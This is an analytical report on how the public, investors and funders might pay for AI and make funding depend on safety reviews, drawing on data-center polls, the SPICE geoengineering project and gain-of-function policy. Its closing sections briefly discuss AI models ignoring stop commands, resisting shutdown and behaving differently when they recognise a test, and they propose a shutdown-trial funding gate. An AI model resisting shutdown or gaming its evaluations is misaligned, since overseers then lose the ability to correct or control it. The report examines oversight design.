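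Researchers at the University of Virginia asked the opposite question, how much money it would take to win people over to a local data center. Their survey of more than 3,200 adults, described in National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), found that 65% opposed one. The 2,642 who did not support one imagined a company negotiating a one-time tax rebate for every resident, and named the rebate at which they would say they supported the project. The median was $10,000, rising to $50,000 in households with incomes above $150,000. But 22% wanted more than $1 million or would not accept any amount.

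The institute calculates that paying everyone in a median-sized county $10,000 would cost $240 million. That payment would win over only about half of the people who had been opposed or neutral, bringing total support, including existing supporters, to just under 60%. Still, $240 million is a plausible sum in this industry. Virginia gave up almost seven times as much in a single year through its sales-tax exemption for data centers.

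Nobody in the study received a rebate, and anyone who expects to bargain has a reason to start high. People also tend to demand far more to accept something unpleasant than they would pay to avoid it. The $10,000 is therefore unreliable as a price, but the contrast with POLITICO's results suggests that opponents feel more strongly than supporters. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) similarly found that 40 percent would consider signing a petition against a local data center, while fewer than one in ten would take action in favor of one.

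Offering people money can also make them less willing to accept a risk. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed people in a Swiss community that was a candidate site for a nuclear waste repository, and 51% said they would accept it. When the interviewers added that every resident would be compensated, acceptance fell to 25%. Some people may have agreed at first out of a sense of duty, which the payment seemed to replace. The 22% in the Virginia study whose price was above $1 million may have been objecting to any sale rather than naming a price.

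### Whether people object to the building or to AI

When pollsters ask opponents of data centers for their reasons, few mention AI. In Gallup's follow-up survey, half of the opponents cited resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining objections were about AI itself. Supporters mainly wanted jobs, which 55% mentioned.

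Electricity bills may matter less to public support for data centers than they appear to. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. After the researchers allowed for people's views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the link with prices was about half as strong. The expected effect on quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor, partly because the term is so broad. Someone who already dislikes a project for any reason will probably also expect it to make the area worse.

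Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed that survey, concluded that Americans judge data centers as they judge other large industrial projects. The Virginia researchers reached almost the opposite conclusion after an experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants (National Security Institute, *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, 2026). People seemed to weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but to treat a data center as a chance to judge the AI industry.

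Another poll measured how much AI affects support for data centers. For ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), Public First asked 2,007 adults whether the country should build more data centers for various purposes. Support was 42% for data centers that serve online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 31% for those that train AI models. Both kinds would use power and water, so the 11-point difference is probably due to AI. Only 34% supported an office for a new AI laboratory, even though it would need no cooling towers.

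Annenberg found that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country did not rise, and neither did the share who wanted more regulation. This casts doubt on the explanation given by Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, that the growing opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general. People may instead have begun to connect an existing worry with local data centers because they can oppose one at a zoning hearing, but have no obvious way to stop a company from training a more powerful model.

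### What safeguards could and could not change

The AI Policy Institute tested whether AI safeguards would make a local data center more acceptable. It gave likely voters three pairs of options and worded the ban the same way each time it appeared.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban, or data centers with no AI-specific rules | 57 | 21 | 22 |
| A ban, or data centers with AI guardrails | 38 | 47 | 15 |
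| Data centers with guardrails, or with no AI-specific rules | 73 | 6 | 21 |

Support for the ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails, so about a third of the ban's support depended on the lack of rules. Members of both parties preferred a data center with guardrails to one without.

This is the best evidence that AI safety measures could win over some opponents, but it does not show that evidence of control would do so. The guardrails combined safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks, and help for workers, such as retraining. A voter worried about her job could have chosen them without thinking about control. The question also assumed that the guardrails would exist and apply to that data center, while a real developer would have to persuade people of both. To separate the effects, a pollster could randomly assign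 people to read about only one part of the package, such as proof that operators can shut the system down or a promise of retraining.

Even with the whole package on offer, 38% preferred a ban. Some of them may have wanted no AI at all, but many probably objected to things that no AI safeguard affects. For example, proving that a model obeys every stop command would not reduce water use or electricity bills.

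People with local objections to data centers need separate assurance, which is in some ways easier to provide. A regulator can require a data center to pay for its own power lines, and a water meter gives the same reading whether or not anyone is testing it. The Rainey Center, a policy group, tested several messages about data centers on voters. After hearing that a data center might bring upgrades to the power grid, 42% said they had become more supportive and about 9% said they had become less so. Arguments about taxes, jobs and inflation also worked better than one about competing with China. However, people are poor judges of how much a message has changed their views, and promised upgrades might not be built.

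Third Way's *What's in It for Me?* found that Americans would accept more data centers only if their communities gained substantially and did not bear the costs. They also did not trust technology companies or the government to protect their interests. Residents therefore need someone else to check a company's promise about bills, just as they do for its promise about safety.

### What people ask for after a day's discussion

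Polls on AI in public services usually ask whether people are comfortable with a use, such as reading medical scans, and seldom ask what they would give up to pay for it. The best evidence on spending comes from small groups that had time to discuss it. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) describes workshops in which 40 people in Cambridge and Liverpool spent a day discussing health, policing, education and energy with AI specialists. The organizers chose participants who roughly reflected the British population and paid them £180 each.

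Participants liked the idea of AI taking over paperwork so that nurses and teachers could spend more time with people. When discussing energy, every group asked who would pay for large upgrades, and many feared that taxpayers would. Others pointed out that families who cannot afford to heat their homes could not afford smart systems either. One person in Liverpool, thinking about self-driving vehicles, said "it would be nice if the trains just worked". Polls rarely let people answer that a technology may be useful but that they would spend the money on something else.

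By the end of the day, participants had set several conditions for using AI in public services:

- Each use should rest on proof that it benefits the public, with targets and monitoring.
- Any money AI saves should stay in the service that saved it.
- Companies should never use personal data from public services for commercial gain.
- Independent regulators should be able to enforce rules as well as issue guidance.
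- Institutions should be able to stop using an AI system that causes problems.

The last two resemble what poll respondents want and reflect the same distrust of both government and industry. The first two are about value for money, which polls on AI safety rarely cover. Participants also seemed less worried about AI escaping control than about who owned it. One in Cambridge called the fear of robots taking over "a distraction" from the power of big companies.

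That difference may come from the agenda. The organizers asked about public services under a new government, and Harris and colleagues note that this focus steered people away from their early worries about job losses. A workshop on superhuman AI might have produced a different list. Forty people are too few to show how common a view is. A university's AI program also commissioned the work, although an outside agency ran it.

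*Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) describes similar research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. The 47 participants lived in Belfast, Brixton in London, and Southampton, and researchers from their own communities helped run the sessions. The participants accepted that AI mattered to the British economy but saw growth as only one part of the public good. They were not convinced that a program would serve the public if it began with the technology and then looked for social problems to solve. They wanted public services to use AI only where it was necessary and effective, and they wanted each community to have more say over how it was used.

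"Necessary" is a demanding condition for spending, because a hospital would have to show both that an AI system works and that more staff or a simpler computer program would not do the job as well. A developer's evidence that it can control the system would be only one part of that case. The two projects therefore suggest that people with time to think ask for more than safety before they approve public money. Neither project gave participants a budget to divide, however, so it is unclear how firmly they would hold to their conditions if doing so meant losing something they wanted.

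### What a prospectus tells investors

People can also pay for AI by buying shares, and the law then requires the company to warn them. A company that offers shares to the American public, as Anthropic did in 2026, must publish a prospectus that describes its business and the main risks of investing. If the prospectus is seriously misleading or leaves out something important, buyers can sue. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the prospectus but does not test the company's products, and every prospectus must state that the commission has neither approved nor disapproved the shares.

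A list of risks is close to the reverse of a safety case, because the company says what might go wrong without having to show that any of it is unlikely. The company with the payment agent could truthfully tell investors that its safeguards "may fail to prevent unauthorized payments" whether its staff missed 4 of 50 planted payments or 40. Lawyers also have good reason to include every risk they can think of, because a company is more likely to be sued over a missing warning than an unnecessary one. A long list of dangers may therefore reflect careful lawyers rather than a dangerous product, and investors can get used to ignoring it.

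Even a startling warning may not put investors off. OpenAI raised billions of dollars after telling early investors that it would be wise to see their money "in the spirit of a donation" and that it was hard to know what role money would play once AI surpassed people.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. They can legally delay a model for safety reasons even if that reduces profits. The public cannot force them to, however, because under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance.

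A prospectus is also written for the wrong people if the aim is to protect everyone an AI system could harm. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, and those who buy shares directly choose that risk. If a company worth $1 trillion released a system that did $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1 trillion. The remaining $4 trillion would fall on people who had never been offered a prospectus or a share of the profits.

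## How funders make money depend on a safety review

A research funder can pay in installments and check that the project is still safe before each one. Project managers call these checkpoints stage gates. By contrast, someone who buys shares in an AI company pays the full price at once, whatever risks the prospectus lists.

### How a stage gate works

A typical stage gate has four steps:

1. Before the project starts, the funder writes down what the team must show to get the next installment.
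2. The team submits its evidence.
3. A panel with no stake in the project examines the evidence.
4. The funder releases the money, delays it until the team has done more work, or stops the project.

Manufacturers adopted the method in the 1980s to drop weak products before spending heavily on them. Slides from the National Academies apply it to research, with a series of gates as investment grows. Early gates are useful because a team that has nearly finished can argue that stopping would waste everything already spent. Writing the criteria in advance also makes it harder for a funder who has grown fond of a project to lower the standard.

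### A balloon, a hose and two baths of water

The British project SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight. Public research councils funded it from 2010, and The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project* puts its cost at £1.6 million. Most of the work was done on computers and in laboratories. But the engineers also wanted to fly a balloon one kilometer up on the end of a hose and pump about 150 liters of water through it, to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. A full-scale hose would have been 20 kilometers long.

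In *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*, Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013) describe how the councils held back the money for the balloon until the team met five criteria. The team had to:

- identify the risks of the test and reduce them to an acceptable level
- comply with the relevant regulations
- plan how to explain the project to the public
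- describe what the technology might lead to, and keep this under review
- find out what the public and interested groups thought of it

Pidgeon and colleagues studied public opinion by recruiting 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham for workshops lasting a day and a half. On the first day, participants were mostly negative about putting particles into the atmosphere. On the second, they learned about the balloon test, drew up their own questions and put them to a SPICE engineer. Some wondered why anyone would test a hose before finding out whether the particles worked, and one said, "I think you could well be wasting a lot of money."

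Almost all of them were willing to let the test go ahead if it was safe for people nearby and the team was open about it. Very few were comfortable with ever using the particles. They also wanted funding decisions to depend as much on ethics and governance as on engineering, and work on international rules to be under way.

The panel that reviewed the evidence in June 2011 consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from civil society. It accepted the workshops as evidence of what the public thought, but the team had not yet consulted environmental groups and other interested parties. The panel also asked for a plan to inform people near the site and a regularly updated account of the project's risks and ethics.

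The councils announced a delay at the end of September. The test had become public by then, and more than 50 organizations signed a petition against it. Many feared the test would give politicians an excuse not to cut emissions. The project's leader, Matthew Watson, wrote in *Testbed delay* (2011) that the panel had prompted the decision and that the SPICE team supported it.

### Why the balloon never flew

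The team called off the test in May 2012. In *Testbed news* (2012), Watson gave three reasons, adding that his colleagues did not agree with all of his views:

- No international agreement covered such experiments, and even a harmless one felt "somewhat premature" to him without rules.
- Someone had applied for a patent on the delivery technology before the project was proposed. The team learned the details only a year into the project, although its members had agreed not to profit from their results.
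- Settling these questions would take time. The balloon data was meant to improve the project's computer models, so a late test would have been of little use.

Accounts differ on how much the review had to do with the test's withdrawal. REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study that a university submitted to Britain's national assessment of research, credits the review framework. Universities have a reason to claim such credit, because the assessment helps to decide their funding. Pidgeon and colleagues mainly blame the patent. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports the team's explanation that its main funder had not given the go-ahead.

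These accounts are compatible. The panel never rejected the test, but without the delay the balloon might well have flown before the patent became a problem. The review therefore greatly changed the work, though SPICE continued on computers and in laboratories. It also missed the question of who owned the technology, which none of its five criteria covered. Several workshop participants raised a related concern, saying without prompting that they distrusted commercial involvement.

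Britain still lacked settled rules for research on reflecting sunlight 14 years later. In May 2026 NERC (2026), one of the councils that had funded SPICE, published another public dialogue on the subject. NERC planned to develop a framework for the research with the government and other funders.

### Paying for more dangerous viruses

Some biologists alter viruses to learn what would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, which is usually called gain-of-function research. The results may help others recognize a dangerous strain early or prepare a vaccine, but an altered virus could also escape and start a pandemic.

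In October 2014, after safety lapses in American laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals through the air. An agency head could exempt urgent work. The government also asked researchers who already had public or private funding to pause this work voluntarily. It planned to write a new policy in under a year, but the pause lasted more than three years.

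The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a review process. Under HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), an agency that wanted to fund a project had to refer it for review if the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a pathogen that researchers had made more dangerous and that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine development and the monitoring of natural viruses were exempt. A group with expertise in science, security, law, ethics and public health then applied eight criteria:

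- Independent experts consider the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future pandemic.
- The potential benefits justify the risks.
- No safer method would answer the question equally well.
- The laboratory can work safely and respond quickly to accidents.
- The researchers will communicate their results responsibly.
- The type of funding allows continued oversight.
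- The research is ethically justifiable.

If a project failed any of these, the group had to recommend against funding it. The agency made the final decision.

### Four projects reviewed

According to HHS's *Research Reviews*, the group reviewed only four projects before a new policy replaced the framework. Two were bird flu studies that the government had first funded in 2013 and then diverted to safer work during the pause. The group accepted them in 2018 after recommending changes, which became conditions of the grants, and the money was released in 2019. The group found the dangerous parts of the other two unacceptable as proposed. One went ahead without those parts, and the other got no money.

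The review therefore changed every project it examined, but the process for selecting those projects was weak. An agency referred its own proposals, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, criticized HHS in 2023 for not defining "reasonably anticipated". An official who wanted to avoid a review could read the phrase narrowly. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that so little was known about the review group's members that outsiders could not tell whether they had the right expertise.

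GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS had not carried out these recommendations by December 2025. HHS also gave other federal officials information about risk reviews but did not publish it. The auditors found broad agreement that the research is risky, but no agreement on the extent to which it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. A panel weighing the benefits against the risks therefore has to estimate both.

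The public had almost no part in this. The 2014 plan asked for comments from "the life sciences community", and the 2017 review group consisted of specialists. A pandemic would endanger far more people than the two baths of water in the SPICE project, but nobody held workshops like the ones on SPICE.

### From weighing risks to banning them

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a stricter policy, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, suspended projects the following month. An article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

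The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July. It bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and is likely to change a biological agent in any of seven ways, such as making it more transmissible or helping it resist treatment. Reviving an extinct pathogen also counts. A single independent body must review any project that might fall under the ban before an agency can fund it.

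The new policy fixes part of the referral problem. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work could be dangerous, and the review body may randomly check up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A team that finds it has created something on the banned list must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days where feasible, and it must publish a report every year.

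But the policy's ban is vague, like the trigger it replaces. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favor tighter rules fear that the wording will cause confusion. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy might be too lax or too strict. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) describes warnings that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The public gets only a minor role, since universities are "encouraged" to put local people on their review committees.

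The ban does not cover companies that take no federal money. CRS's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), written by researchers who advise Congress, notes that federal policy generally does not reach private research, apart from rules on certain listed pathogens and toxins. The ban also generally does not apply to work done purely on computers, even if it involves designing new biological agents, but the White House will set up a group to monitor how AI and biology are being combined.

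### What AI funders ask for

Few AI funders make funding depend on evidence that people can control the system. Among large public funders, the European Union comes fairly close to doing so. Applicants to its research program, Horizon Europe, complete an ethics self-assessment with questions about AI, such as whether a system could discriminate against people. Reviewers can add conditions to the grant, and the European Commission must reject or end a project that it finds ethically unacceptable. However, the process does not require developers to show how often a model obeys a stop command.

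Programs that award supercomputer time tend to select projects on criteria other than safety. Reviewers for INCITE, which awards time on some of the US Department of Energy's most powerful machines, judge the quality of the science and whether the team's software can use the machine well. Both criteria are sensible for sharing a scarce resource, but a team could meet them with a model that nobody knows how to shut down.

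Some funders pay for safety research itself. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI under control. That year the philanthropy Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical work on AI safety. Such funders choose projects mainly because the subject is useful, which does not ensure that a team will run its experiments carefully.

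Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI has tried something closer to a stage gate, withholding grants until applicants have discussed the possible harms of their projects with a review panel. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey afterward thought the process had influenced their design, according to *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2021). This influence was self-reported, and the panel could ask for changes more easily than it could check whether they worked.

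Investors already attach conditions like these to funding for reasons other than safety. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured its business by the end of the year. A government can also use funding conditions to discourage safety rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to consider withholding some grants from states with AI laws that his administration thought too burdensome.

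### What governments spend on checking

A safety review also needs people who can carry it out. The table compares early or recent funding for four national AI safety bodies, with the last column in each country's own currency.

| Country | Public funding | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | S$50 million over five years | About S$1.70 |
| Britain | £66 million a year | About £0.95 |
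| Canada | C$50 million over five years | About C$0.24 |
| United States | Up to $10 million for 2024 | About $0.03 |

Australia committed A$29.9 million when it announced its own institute in late 2025. These budgets do not all cover the same things. Singapore's money went to a center that also studies other technologies, and the American institute can draw on staff elsewhere in its parent agency. The gaps are still large. Virginia's tax exemption for data centers cost 160 times as much in fiscal year 2025 as Congress set aside for the American institute.

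### Anthropic holds back its own money

A company can also delay its own spending. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model for at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had led to the delay, and smaller experiments are continuing. Anthropic will also hold back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable AI.

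The delay resembles a stage gate, except that Anthropic, not an independent panel, decides when it is ready to continue. The delay still sets Anthropic back against its competitors, and the company could have avoided it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably small partly because Anthropic's competitors are still training their models. But the forecast measures only timing. Even if the delay postponed nothing, it could be worthwhile if the work done in those six weeks made the next model much harder to steal or easier to control.

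### A gate for a publicly funded AI project

Suppose a university asks for time on a national supercomputer to train an AI agent that will manage the university's servers. The funder could release the computing time in three installments.

| Before the team may | It must provide | What would stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | A safety case for the computers it will run on, an off switch on separate wiring, and a list of patents and financial interests | An undisclosed interest, or no access for outside evaluators |
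| Connect it to real servers | 3,000 shutdown trials without a failure, and drills in which staff catch planted errors | One failed shutdown, or signs that the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test |
| Run it for another year | An incident log, and new trials for every new version | An incident that the team did not report within 24 hours |

The first installment is the hardest to judge because the model does not exist yet. The panel could examine only the team's plans, its equipment and perhaps a smaller model. But it could insist that the model be trained on computers disconnected from the internet, so that it could do less harm if the plans were wrong.

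The funder would appoint and pay the panel and publish its members' names. Like the SPICE panel, it would include someone from outside science and engineering. It would be free to publish its findings and to refuse the next installment. Small projects could declare themselves exempt, but the panel would check a random quarter of those declarations each year.

A pass would be weaker evidence than it might seem. A model that ignores one stop command in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, while one that ignores one in 10,000 has a 74% chance. If a team could make small changes and retry until it passed, the worse model would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The panel would therefore need to see every attempt.

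### Where the gate could fail

A developer with enough private money could ignore these conditions, as a company with no federal money can ignore the pathogen ban. But governments also support private AI projects through measures such as tax exemptions and loan guarantees, and they could attach the same conditions to those. Under the pathogen policy, an institution that takes federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous experiments in all its life-science research, including work that others pay for. A similar rule for AI would cover more projects, although a company might turn down the public money or move to a state with easier terms.

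The forecast about Anthropic supports the objection that rivals will carry on regardless. This objection matters little for most university projects, because a 90-day review of an agent that manages servers would not change who builds the most powerful AI, but it matters much more for a national project meant to compete with the leading companies. A government would have to decide whether being first mattered more than the review, or persuade other countries to make funding depend on similar reviews. Both American pauses on pathogen research relied on policies that took much longer than planned, so a developer would also have reason to doubt a promise of a quick review.

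Some safety research needs capable or badly behaved models. Someone who studies why models resist shutdown may need a model that does, which would fail the second gate in the table. The suspended tuberculosis projects show how a broad rule can stop work that few people fear. A funder could let researchers keep a model that resists shutdown on sealed computers indefinitely if they showed that no safer method would answer their question equally well, as the 2017 pathogen framework requires. Reviewers would still have to read the plans carefully, since any team could call its work safety research.

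Reviews can also become routine, especially if the same panel reads dozens of similar applications and teams learn which phrases it likes. The Nimrod aircraft, for example, had a completed safety case. One remedy is to publish every decision, including refusals, with the reasons for it, so that outsiders can see whether the panel ever rejects an application. HHS kept the details of the two proposals it rejected private because it had not funded the work, so researchers planning similar experiments could not use them to learn what HHS would refuse to fund.
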